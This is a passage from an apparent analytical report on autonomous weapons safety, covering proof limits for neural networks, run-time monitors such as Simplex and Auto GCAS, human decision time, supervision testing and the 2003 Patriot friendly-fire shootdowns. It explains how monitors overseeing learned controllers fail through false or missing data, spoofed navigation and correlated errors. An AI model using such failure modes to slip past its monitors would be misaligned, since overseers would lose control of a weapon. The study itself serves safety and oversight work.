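Real changes to an image are usually larger. Another set of problems in the 2026 competition involved a moving camera. The best tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but the camera typically moved only ten micrometres or turned 0.00025 degrees. A drone approaching at 50 metres a second covers ten micrometres in 0.2 microseconds. An enemy who paints the drone, or flies it in front of a low sun, changes the image far more than these proofs cover.

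The proofs also cover only photographs that the engineers already have. The gun could try to prove robustness for each new image before firing, but a drone at 50 metres a second crosses the gun's two-kilometre range in 40 seconds. In the competition, the winning tool had 100 seconds for each transformer problem and still left more than a third undecided. Incomplete tools are faster, and the gun could use one to reject any image whose label the tool cannot prove robust in time. The gun would then hold its fire more often, including against some real attacks. It could still shoot at a helicopter if the network mistook it for a drone and the tool proved that label robust.

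## Limits enforced while the weapon operates

Engineers who cannot prove that a neural network behaves safely can put a simpler program, called a run-time monitor, between the network and the machine. The monitor checks what the network is about to do and overrides it before it crosses a set limit. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) calls this the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until methods for verifying networks improve.

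The approach also makes updates easier. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that a monitor doesn't become harder to verify when the controller it watches grows more complex, and doesn't need to be verified again when that controller changes. If engineers retrain a weapon's network, testers may have to start their 2,995 trials again, but a proof about the monitor still holds. The proof covers only the limits that the monitor enforces, so Hobbs and colleagues do not treat it as a substitute for confidence in the main controller.

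### The Simplex architecture

The standard design, called Simplex, dates from the 1990s. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has a second steering wheel and a second set of brakes. Suppose that a learned program steers a drone that has to stay inside a square area. Several times a second, the following happens:

1. The complex controller, here the learned program, proposes a command, such as "continue north".
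2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed and predicts what would happen if the drone obeyed this command for one short interval and the fallback then took over.
3. The switching rule lets the command through if the drone would stay inside the area. Otherwise, it hands control to the fallback.
4. The fallback, a simple program that engineers have verified in advance, turns the drone away from the boundary and flies it in a circle inside the area.

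The switching rule is the hardest part to design because a machine can be within its limits and already beyond saving. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. If its brakes can slow it by at most a metres per second every second, a car at distance d from the wall can stop only if its speed v satisfies

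v² ≤ 2ad

Engineers work with two regions. The larger contains every state the limits allow, and the smaller contains the states from which the fallback can still keep the machine within those limits. As *Certified Control* (2021) explains, the monitor has to switch to the fallback at the edge of the smaller region.

Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the complex controller. Some systems return it as soon as the machine is safe, which could make the drone swing back and forth near the boundary. Others leave the fallback in control until a further condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

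The fallback can be an older design that people already trust. *Certified Control* describes how the Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that when the fallback is too complicated to prove safe in advance, checks during operation can replace that proof. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16s and sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions.

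### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best-documented monitor of this kind is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has flown on American F-16s since late 2014. It monitors a human pilot, who corresponds to the complex controller in Simplex, and stops the pilot from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

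Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that predicts whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground, based on the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map. If it predicts a crash, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity). It uses no machine learning, and the pilot can override it.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues describe how his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger in time but could only radio him to recover, which he did three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Radio calls are sometimes enough, as in December 2025, when they woke a Taiwanese pilot whose F-16V,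 which lacked the system, had dropped from 20,000 feet to 6,000, according to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026).

Auto GCAS pulls the aircraft up later than a human pilot would. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and a system that acted early would disrupt their attacks. The requirements quoted by Air Combat Command, which runs the U.S. Air Force's fighter units, therefore allow it to activate only when it has to prevent a collision. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that its first save came during a steep strafing attack, a split second before impact.

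Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed activation a nuisance. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), the agreed description of a good recovery is "timely and aggressive", meaning that the aircraft comes right up to a safety buffer above the ground without entering it. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, when the pilot might still be about to pull up.

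To test for nuisances, pilots have to fly manoeuvres close to the ground that don't need a rescue and check that the system doesn't intervene. Their judgment matters too, since only they know what they were about to do. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on whether it avoided nuisances and whether its automatic pull-up resembled what they would have done themselves. Training that let pilots check the system's reliability also helped. Trust directly affects safety because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off.

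The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, whom NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) quoted on 2 December. This is the latest count, but it may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers on a web page that still describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as future plans. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes, but a count of saves cannot confirm that because it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Even so, armed forces evidently find the record convincing. The F-35 has had the system since 2019, Israel is buying it for its F-16s, and the U.S. Navy will begin installing it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation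 Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than most monitors on weapons would have, because the ground doesn't move or hide, engineers have mapped it, and climbing away from it is nearly always safe.

### A drone confined to an area

The drone in the square area needs a similar prediction. Suppose that it flies straight at the boundary at 50 metres a second. The monitor and the controls take one second to respond, the measured position may be wrong by 15 metres, and the drone travels another 100 metres towards the boundary while it turns. The monitor must therefore act at least this far from the boundary:

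50 m/s × 1 s + 15 m + 100 m = 165 m

To verify the limit, engineers have to establish the speed, the delay, the position error and the size of the turn, but not how the learned program chooses its route.

Higher speeds need much more room. At 100 metres a second, with the same sideways force, the turn takes 400 metres instead of 100, and the total rises from 165 metres to 515. Wind can also add to the distance. At the original speed, a tailwind of 15 metres a second carries the drone farther during both the delay and the turn, so it needs about 232 metres. If the engineers assumed still air and set the monitor to act at 165 metres, the drone could end up 67 metres outside its area. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real machine differs significantly from it.

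The margin also takes up 30% of the square if the square is two kilometres wide and the margin is 165 metres along each side. A monitor that also checks the drone's heading can let the drone use much of the margin, for example to fly parallel to the boundary, but then there is more to verify.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother kind of limit on the X-62A, the modified F-16 used in the dogfight trials. Their program mixes the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches a limit instead of switching suddenly. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, it kept the aircraft within its limits on area, altitude and g-force, even when pilots deliberately tried to break them. Fourteen successes alone would show, at 95% confidence, only that the program fails in at most about 19% of such scenarios.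 The mathematical argument behind the program is stronger evidence, but it depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. A human pilot gave the commands on these flights, although the method is also meant for AI.

### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure whether the weapon is about to cross it.

| Limit | What the monitor measures | Enforceable? |
|---|---|---|
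| Area | Position | Yes, while the position is trustworthy |
| Altitude | Air pressure or radar height | Yes |
| Time | A clock | Yes |
| Ammunition | Number of shots | Yes |
| Loss of link | Time since the last valid message | Yes |
| No shots at aircraft that identify themselves as friendly | Transponder replies | Yes, for replies it receives |
| No shots at civilians | Nothing simple | No |

A clock on the drone gun could cut the firing circuit after two hours, and an angle sensor could cut it whenever the barrel points outside the sector. Both would work no matter how badly the targeting software malfunctioned.

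The monitor would have to recognise civilians to enforce the last limit, so it would need the same perception that it is supposed to check.

Engineers could train a second image recogniser separately and let the gun fire only when both agree. That would probably prevent some mistaken shots, but the two could still make the same mistakes, as separately written programs do. The second recogniser therefore wouldn't provide the kind of guarantee that a clock or an angle sensor can.

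In earlier tests of the X-62A, people locked onto the targets while the AI flew the aircraft, but in a later series the AI locked onto them itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The limits that Singletary and colleagues tested could keep such an AI above a minimum altitude, but would not stop it from locking onto an airliner. Limits on area and time can still protect civilians indirectly if a commander chooses a place and time with few of them around.

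### When the fallback fails

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that Simplex keeps a machine safe only if the monitor and fallback run correctly. If they share a computer with the complex controller, one crash could disable all three. *S3A* (2012) describes a version that puts the monitor and fallback on a separate chip, so they keep working even if malware infects the complex controller.

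A separate chip doesn't help if the data are wrong or missing. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V disappeared at sea after its pilot reported a fault in the mission computer. He could no longer see his flight path or determine his altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The jet did not have Auto GCAS, but a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that the system would not have worked anyway, because it uses data from the mission computer. Hobbs and colleagues list a requirement that Auto GCAS stay inactive when a system it depends on has failed. This avoids a violent pull-up based on false data, but it leaves pilots without protection when they may need it most.

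In war, the enemy will try to cause such failures. An American navy engineer quoted in Eurasia Review's *US Navy Demonstrates Successful Drone Ship Landing Without GPS* calls satellite navigation the first link an adversary tries to cut. Without it, the drone would have to estimate its position from its own movements. At the aircraft drift rate given earlier, 0.8 nautical miles an hour, the error grows by about 25 metres a minute, and a small drone with cheaper sensors would probably do worse. The monitor can allow for this by acting farther from the boundary, at about 412 metres instead of 165 after ten minutes without satellite signals. After about 34 minutes, the margins on opposite sides of the two-kilometre square would meet in the middle, and the monitor could not treat any part of the area as safe.

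False satellite signals are more dangerous than missing ones because the monitor may not detect them and would then enforce the boundary in the wrong place. Cameras and motion sensors helped the Navy's drone land on a moving ship, and a monitor could also use cameras to check its position. But the monitor would then depend on software that interprets images, which is much harder to verify than a position reading.

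Some weapons also have no safe way to stop. A ground robot can halt, but a winged drone has to keep flying, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling as a fallback. That works only until the battery runs low. While a drone with a warhead still has enough power, the monitor must send it to a suitable place to land, crash or destroy itself. If drones are instead set to fly home whenever they lose their link, an enemy can end the attack by jamming them. This gives commanders a reason to let the drones continue without a link, and therefore without a supervisor who can stop them.

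The obvious fallback for a ship's gun is to hold fire, but if a missile is a few seconds away, it could destroy the ship and kill the crew. Firing, however, could hit a friendly aircraft. Simplex requires a state from which the fallback leads to safety, and here there may be none. People have to choose between these risks before the attack, and a monitor can only enforce their choice. If they forbid the gun to fire into a sector that friendly aircraft use, the monitor will also block the shot when a missile comes from that direction.

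## How much time is left for a human decision

A run-time monitor enforces choices that people made before an attack. Once the attack begins, whether anyone can still overrule those choices depends on the decision time, which runs from when a person can first judge an engagement to the last moment an approval or veto can affect it.

### Calculating decision time

Suppose that a missile flies towards a ship at 900 metres a second, five metres above the waves. The ship's radar stands 20 metres above the water, and the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is fairly close. For a radar and a target at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, a standard formula gives the distance in kilometres at which the target appears:

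4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

Here that is 27.6 kilometres. Assume that the radar and its software need eight seconds to work out the missile's course, and that the ship must stop it at least two kilometres away, because debris from a closer hit could still strike the ship. An interceptor takes two seconds to fly that far. The missile has 25.6 kilometres to cover before it reaches the two-kilometre limit, so

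decision time = 25.6 km ÷ 0.9 km/s − 8 s − 2 s ≈ 18 s

If four such missiles arrive together and one operator judges them in turn, each gets less than five seconds. Other changes to the example matter just as much:

| Change to the example | Decision time |
|---|---|
| None | 18.4 seconds |
| Tracking takes four seconds instead of eight | 22.4 seconds |
| The missile flies at 300 metres a second | 75 seconds |
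| A helicopter carries the radar 1,000 metres above the ship | 143 seconds |
| The crew wants time for a second shot if the first misses | 10.8 seconds |
| Four missiles arrive together | 4.6 seconds each |

The figure for a second shot assumes that the interceptor flies at 1,000 metres a second and that the crew needs two seconds to see whether it hit. The first interceptor must then launch while the missile is still 10.6 kilometres away. If each shot succeeds 80% of the time and misses are independent, a second shot raises the ship's chance of stopping the missile from 80% to 96%, but an operator who uses all 18 seconds to decide has time for only one shot.

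How much time a crew has to decide depends partly on the equipment its navy buys. Better sensors placed farther forward, such as those on the helicopter, give the crew minutes instead of seconds, at least until the enemy shoots the helicopter down or builds a faster missile.

A rocket fired at an armoured vehicle from 100 metres away at 300 metres a second arrives in a third of a second, and the vehicle's active protection system has to detect it, aim and fire within that time. *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. A system that reacts in half a millisecond could stop one launched from within ten metres.

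### What a person can do in that time

People typically take about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on. That would take up most of the rocket's flight, and the press would give the vehicle no information beyond what its sensors had already detected. Judging whether to fire takes much longer, although there are few good measurements of how long it takes in combat.

Two incidents in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study by CNAS analyst Paul Scharre (2016), give a rough idea of how much time is left for a human decision. In 2009, the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched itself off over the Atlantic after ice blocked the airspeed sensors. The pilots took 11 seconds just to work out, correctly, that they had lost their airspeed readings. The mistakes they made afterwards killed all 228 people on board.

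In the other incident, over Serbia in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E was steering a bomb by video towards a suspected radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the weapons officer announced that he was ditching the bomb in a field. The crew therefore needed at most nine seconds to recognise the problem and act on it, but they were already watching the picture closely and had only one weapon to think about.

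The two incidents suggest that 18 seconds may be enough for a trained and attentive operator to catch a mistake about a single missile, if the display makes the mistake visible, but they cannot show how long an average crew would take. Under five seconds for each of four missiles is probably too little time to do more than accept or reject what the software proposes.

More time also lets people use information that the machine lacks. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes rather than seconds, and he reported a malfunction because a real first strike with only five missiles made no sense to him. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. A ship's operator might remember that a friendly helicopter is due back on the same bearing as the incoming object. Eighteen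 seconds is long enough to remember that but may not be long enough to call the pilot and get an answer.

Scharre also notes that in chess games with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, a person working with a computer adds nothing to its play and may make it worse. Chess is a poor model for air defence in one respect, because a chess computer has complete information about the board. An operator who knows something the radar cannot detect has more to contribute than a chess player.

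### What "on the loop" means at different speeds

A human on the loop can veto an engagement only before the weapon fires, or before the interceptor hits if the crew can destroy it in flight. The calculation above gives the latest useful moment for an approval. A system that fires as soon as it has tracked the missile, eight seconds after detection, leaves the crew no time to veto the first shot, even though an approval up to 18 seconds later would still have been in time. Anyone checking a claim of human supervision therefore has to look at the firing rule as well as the radar's range. If the system waits ten seconds before it fires, the crew has ten seconds for a veto but less chance of a second shot.

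Remote supervision shortens the time further. If the picture reaches the supervisor one second late and the order to stop takes another second to travel back, the supervisor has two seconds less to decide.

A supervisor who is too slow to prevent the first mistake can still limit the damage. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm that a malfunctioning system can do before someone corrects it, which depends partly on how fast the system works. Suppose a faulty gun starts a mistaken engagement every three seconds, and its supervisor takes 11 seconds from the first one to understand what is happening and stop the gun. By then it will have started four engagements. Stopping it at that point may be much better than letting it empty its magazine, but it is too late to protect the people in the first four aircraft.

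For the vehicle's protection system, even this limited role largely disappears. SIPRI counted 17 models and found that all were designed to carry out the whole process alone, too quickly for a person to authorise or supervise each engagement. The crew can switch the system off if it goes wrong. In practice, the human decision is whether to switch it on in a street where soldiers or civilians are standing near the vehicle, since many of these systems fire explosives at the incoming projectile. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper from INSS at the US National Defense University, recommends timing warnings so that a person can respond before the consequence, which is impossible for a single rocket fired from 100 metres.

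### How automatic modes divide the work

Warships offer the clearest examples of modes designed around these limits. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025) reports for the US Navy that Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun, is the last line of protection on many warships. In manual mode, Phalanx recommends firing and an operator fires the gun. In automatic mode, the system itself searches for targets, fires at them and assesses whether it has destroyed them.

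According to SIPRI, the weapon's software checks whether an object is getting closer, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls between two limits that the crew can adjust. Few close-in weapons have equipment for querying an approaching aircraft's identity, so the crew has to keep track of civilian and friendly flights.

Aegis, which coordinates many of a warship's sensors and weapons, handles slower engagements as well. The US Navy says it cuts the time from detection to engagement to seconds, though in the usual description, operators still select the weapon. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the full automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the automatic modes of both Aegis and the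 army's Patriot system exist for raids so large that they would overwhelm the operators. He adds that crews can quickly return to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

The American C-RAM system is a land version of Phalanx that uses the same basic weapon but gives people a different job. It protects bases from rockets and mortar shells, often at airfields with friendly aircraft overhead. The system automatically avoids firing into a sector around each friendly aircraft, but an operator must still confirm that the target is a rocket or shell and that the way is clear before it fires. Scharre thinks this combines the strengths of software and people, because the software tracks aircraft more reliably than a person could, while the operator can react to something the designers did not foresee. But the operator's check depends on their attention, and it becomes a formality if they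 come to approve every target.

Researchers disagree about how well this division of work succeeds. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued automated features in 28 air defence systems and examined four systems involved in the destruction of civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that automation has moved operators from active control to passive supervision and left them with tasks that are minimal but impossibly complex. Their four cases were all failures, so they cannot show how often operators succeed. Bode and Watts also support a treaty that would require meaningful human control. But the time available supports their conclusion in the fastest cases, because an operator with five seconds per missile has little opportunity for active control, however well trained.

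### The argument from speed

Supporters of more automation argue that armed forces will have little choice. If one side's software can find a target and decide to attack in two seconds while the other side's crew takes 20, the faster side may destroy the slower side's weapons before they fire. The slower side then has to automate too. Its faster attacks leave the first side less time to respond, which gives the first side a reason to remove any human checks it had kept.

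Scharre partly agrees. He expects that an enemy's autonomous weapons could speed up operations and create more situations in which a defender needs automatic modes. But he adds that people could often still approve targets without much delay, since they need not steer the weapon after choosing its target.

The new chapter on the future in the US joint targeting doctrine of April 2026 says that completely autonomous weapons may be needed because of enemies' progress in AI as well as the speed of war. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems, and predicts a move towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the terms used here, people would move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

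The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight, and makes commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so readers have to rely on the passages Bloomberg selected.

Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter describes a possible future. The statement also leaves room for systems that fire without human approval of each shot. Phalanx can select and fire at a missile without approval, but because it follows fixed rules, the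 Pentagon can say that no AI made the choice. And if switching on the automatic mode counts as the critical decision, a human is "in the loop" for every shot that follows. To check the official's claim, a verifier would need to know which decisions the Pentagon considers critical.

### Which missions are really bound by seconds

The argument from speed is strongest in defense against an incoming weapon, such as a missile fired at a ship, because the crew must respond before it hits. Most attacks allow more time, because the attacker decides when to begin and the target may stay where it is for hours or years. For example, a commander can take ten more minutes to approve a strike on a bridge without losing the chance to hit it.

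Software can make such decisions feel more urgent than they are. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported in June on software agents intended to produce targets much faster. Producing a target in seconds does not usually mean that people have only seconds to decide whether to strike it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets. For fixed targets, this problem depends on how many targets the armed forces choose to process, and they could solve it with more analysts or fewer strikes.

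Mobile targets lie in between. Suppose a missile launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, detecting and locating it takes one minute, and a weapon needs six minutes to reach it. That leaves three minutes, and a 30-second human review uses a sixth of them, so automating approval would help much less than moving the weapon closer.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the American military developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, which could fly up to 70 miles, search an area of 62 square miles and attack launchers that matched its library of targets. It succeeded in tests, but Work writes that the Pentagon never fielded it because the risk of unintended engagements seemed too high, especially with larger areas and longer searches. A person could not approve its attacks because it had no data link, not because there was too little time. A link would have allowed a person to intervene, but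 it would have added cost and given the enemy something to attack.

The same is true of drones that attack after jamming has cut their link. Speed and jamming are separate reasons for autonomy, and faster decisions do not restore a lost link. Scharre points out that jamming does not always cut off all communication. A well-equipped force may keep a short-range, low-bandwidth link, which could be enough for someone in a nearby vehicle to approve a target.

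Even a race to fire first depends on missile flight time as well as decision speed. Suppose one side decides in two seconds, the other needs 20, and both spot each other at the same moment. If a missile takes a minute to fly between them, the slower side still launches 42 seconds before the first missile arrives. If the flight takes ten seconds, the missile destroys the slower side's launcher eight seconds before its crew decides. The argument therefore holds for fights at very short range, with very fast missiles, or with large numbers of weapons arriving together. In a close air battle, a person might still approve an enemy aircraft as a target beforehand and leave the manoeuvring to software.

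In the last of these cases, large numbers, the shortage of time is partly a staffing problem. Four operators could each take one of the four missiles and have 18 seconds instead of five, if they don't confuse the tracks or fire at the same missile. Adding operators doesn't help when the limit is a rocket's flight time, and this difference matters when someone claims that speed rules out human approval.

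In an interview in the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre also rejects the idea that automatic defences set a precedent for weapons that search for targets on their own. He says the two would be comparable only if a navy switched Aegis to its full automatic mode, pointed the ship at enemy territory and took everybody off. Aegis has a crew on board that can turn it off, and it reacts to objects coming towards it, whereas an unsupervised weapon of this kind goes to its targets, often over places that nobody has cleared.

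Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, attributes the Western alliance's strength over eighty years partly to its moral legitimacy. If he is right, an attack that saves 20 seconds but kills the wrong people may leave the attacker worse off by damaging that legitimacy. This consideration is weaker for a ship about to be hit, because its crew may die before any political consequences follow.

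### When opposing systems meet

If both sides automate, each has to rely on a system it has never tested against the other's. Armed forces keep their software secret because an enemy who can predict a weapon's behaviour can exploit it.

In a simplified example, two countries have automatic defences along a border, and each launches 20% more drones than it counts on the other side. The rule looks cautious in a test against an opponent that holds steady at ten drones, because the system launches 12 and stops. When the two systems face each other and take turns every five seconds, ten drones become about 89 after one minute. Both systems have met their specifications, and neither government has decided to escalate. A supervisor who took 11 seconds to understand what was happening would be two responses behind.

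Scharre's example of such an interaction is the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. After an investigation, US regulators blamed a program that sold a large block of investments in 20 minutes, when a sale of that size would normally have taken several hours. Other firms' high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and prices fell rapidly. People supervised the market the whole time, but the programs could do a great deal of damage before anyone stepped in.

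Later investigators disputed that explanation. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance behind the crash. Independent researchers have blamed a combination of causes. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. Experts with access to trading records still disagreed after five years. Investigators of a sudden exchange of fire would probably find it harder to agree on a cause, since much of the evidence would be secret or destroyed.

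The comparison is also limited because trading programs can react to one another thousands of times a second through a shared price, while weapons have to travel and run out of ammunition. This should make a military chain reaction slower and give people more chances to interrupt it. But the harm would be harder to reverse, since share prices recovered much of their loss the same day and deaths are permanent. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists "flash war" among the possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons. The evidence for it is mostly this kind of analogy, together with accidents in complicated systems such as nuclear plants, where events can unfold too fast for operators to respond. This evidence makes a flash war plausible but gives no basis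 for estimating how likely one is.

The most important difference is that a stock market has an authority that can impose a pause. After the crash, regulators introduced more "circuit breakers", which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Exchanges triggered more than 1,000 of them on one day in August 2015. A halt binds every trader in the affected shares, so nobody loses by stopping while a rival continues.

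Armed forces have to build their own circuit breakers. Scharre suggests that a human in the loop can act as one, because requiring approval keeps one mistaken engagement from leading straight to the next. But a commander who orders a ten-second pause cannot make the enemy pause too, and a missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers nine kilometres in that time.

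## Testing whether a supervisor catches the machine's errors

A person who has to approve each engagement can stop a mistaken one only if they notice the mistake. Testers can measure how often people notice, just as they can measure how often a radar loses a target. Unless they do, nobody knows how much safety the person adds. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, began studying the Patriot air defence system in the late 1970s. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) describes Army testers who treated soldiers' performance as a support issue rather than part of the system's performance, and expected to assess it mostly with questionnaires.

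### What a supervisor adds

Suppose that a machine errs in a fraction e of its engagements and the supervisor catches a share c of those errors. The rate at which errors get past both is

e(1 − c)

If the machine errs once in 1,000 engagements and the supervisor catches half of the errors, one engagement in 2,000 still goes wrong. To bring the rate down to one in a million, the supervisor would have to catch 999 of every 1,000 errors.

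Testers can't wait for the machine to supply those errors, because 299 of them would take about 299,000 engagements. They plant errors instead, for example by showing the crew a simulated helicopter that the software has labelled as a drone, and record whether the crew vetoes the shot. The formula for trials without a failure then gives the number of planted errors that the crew must catch, without a miss, to support a claim at 95% confidence:

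| Claim: supervisor catches at least | Errors that still pass, if the machine errs once in 1,000 | Planted errors needed, with no miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 5 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 29 |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 in a million | 2,995 |

Most crews will miss some of the planted errors. If a crew catches 45 out of 50, the sample is so small that testers can claim only that it catches at least about 80% of errors. Pooling the results of several crews saves time, but it can hide one bad crew, just as random trials of the drone gun could hide one bad combination of base, season and crew.

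Testers have to count wrongful vetoes as well as caught errors, because a supervisor who vetoed every engagement would catch every error. Suppose the machine errs in 100 of 100,000 engagements, and the supervisor catches half the errors but also stops 2% of the correct engagements. The supervisor then prevents 50 errors and makes 1,998 wrongful vetoes, or about 40 for each error prevented. That may be acceptable if a wrongful veto delays an attack on a bridge by ten minutes, but clearly not if each one lets a missile through to a ship.

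### Why the two sets of errors overlap

The machine and its supervisor may fail together, as separately written programs do. If the machine errs once in 1,000 engagements and a trained operator working alone errs once in 100, both will be wrong once in 100,000 only if their errors are independent. Air defence operators rarely see the aircraft itself. They see a symbol on a screen, which a computer has drawn from the same radar signals that the software used to classify the aircraft. If interference makes the software detect a missile that does not exist, the operator will see a missile on the screen too.

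The operator's catch rate depends on the kind of error. Suppose the machine errs in one engagement in 1,000, and half of these errors come from applying a bad rule to good data. The operator catches 95% of that half, because he can see that the supposed missile is flying too slowly. The other half come from false data that look convincing on the screen, and the operator catches 5% of them. The overall catch rate is 50%, so one engagement in 2,000 goes wrong.

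If testers plant only errors of the first kind, they will measure a catch rate of 95% and predict one wrong engagement in 20,000, which is a tenth of the true rate. They may well plant only these errors, because changing the label on a simulated track is easier than imitating a faulty radar. To catch errors of the second kind, the operator needs information that the software did not use, such as a flight schedule, a radio call or a second sensor.

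### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's software sorts the objects its radar detects into aircraft and several kinds of missile. A human is in the loop in its semi-automatic mode and on the loop in its automatic mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the coalition used Patriot to stop ballistic missiles. Patriot crews had no general air defence role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

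The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or casualties. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. By Hawley's count, the US units made 11 engagements, so 18% were against friendly aircraft.

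The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*. The software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. Hawley writes that the crew had less than ten seconds to decide, and they fired.

Several safeguards had already failed by then. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power while appearing to its crew to work normally (FlightGlobal, 2004). A British minister also blamed the software's broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles (Hansard, 2004). The battery had no voice or data connection to its battalion headquarters, which might have known that a Tornado was due. The British inquiry added that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to a copy of its findings posted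 on a pilots' forum as *Gulf Tornado BOI Published (Merged)*.

After this loss, commanders wanted a second look before any further shot. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, explains that they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant to prepare for a shot, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready.

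The interceptor's own seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's earlier paper both describe the aircraft as misclassified, but on this later account the software had classified something that did not exist, and the aircraft happened to be nearby. If so, the operators could not have noticed an aircraft-like speed or course on the false track, but they could still have asked whether any other radar had detected the missile.

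The standby rule was a new form of human supervision, introduced during a war. Testing it with one simulated false track would probably have revealed the problem, because the launcher would have fired in the simulator as soon as somebody gave the order. The Army's inquiry recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor after launch. Hawley considers that unfair, since the crews did what the Army had taught them.

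### What the Army knew beforehand

Earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The Army assumed that operators would make up for this, but Hawley found that nobody had tested the assumption. The crews' training did not take the test results into account either. An Army inquiry criticised that training for "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air.

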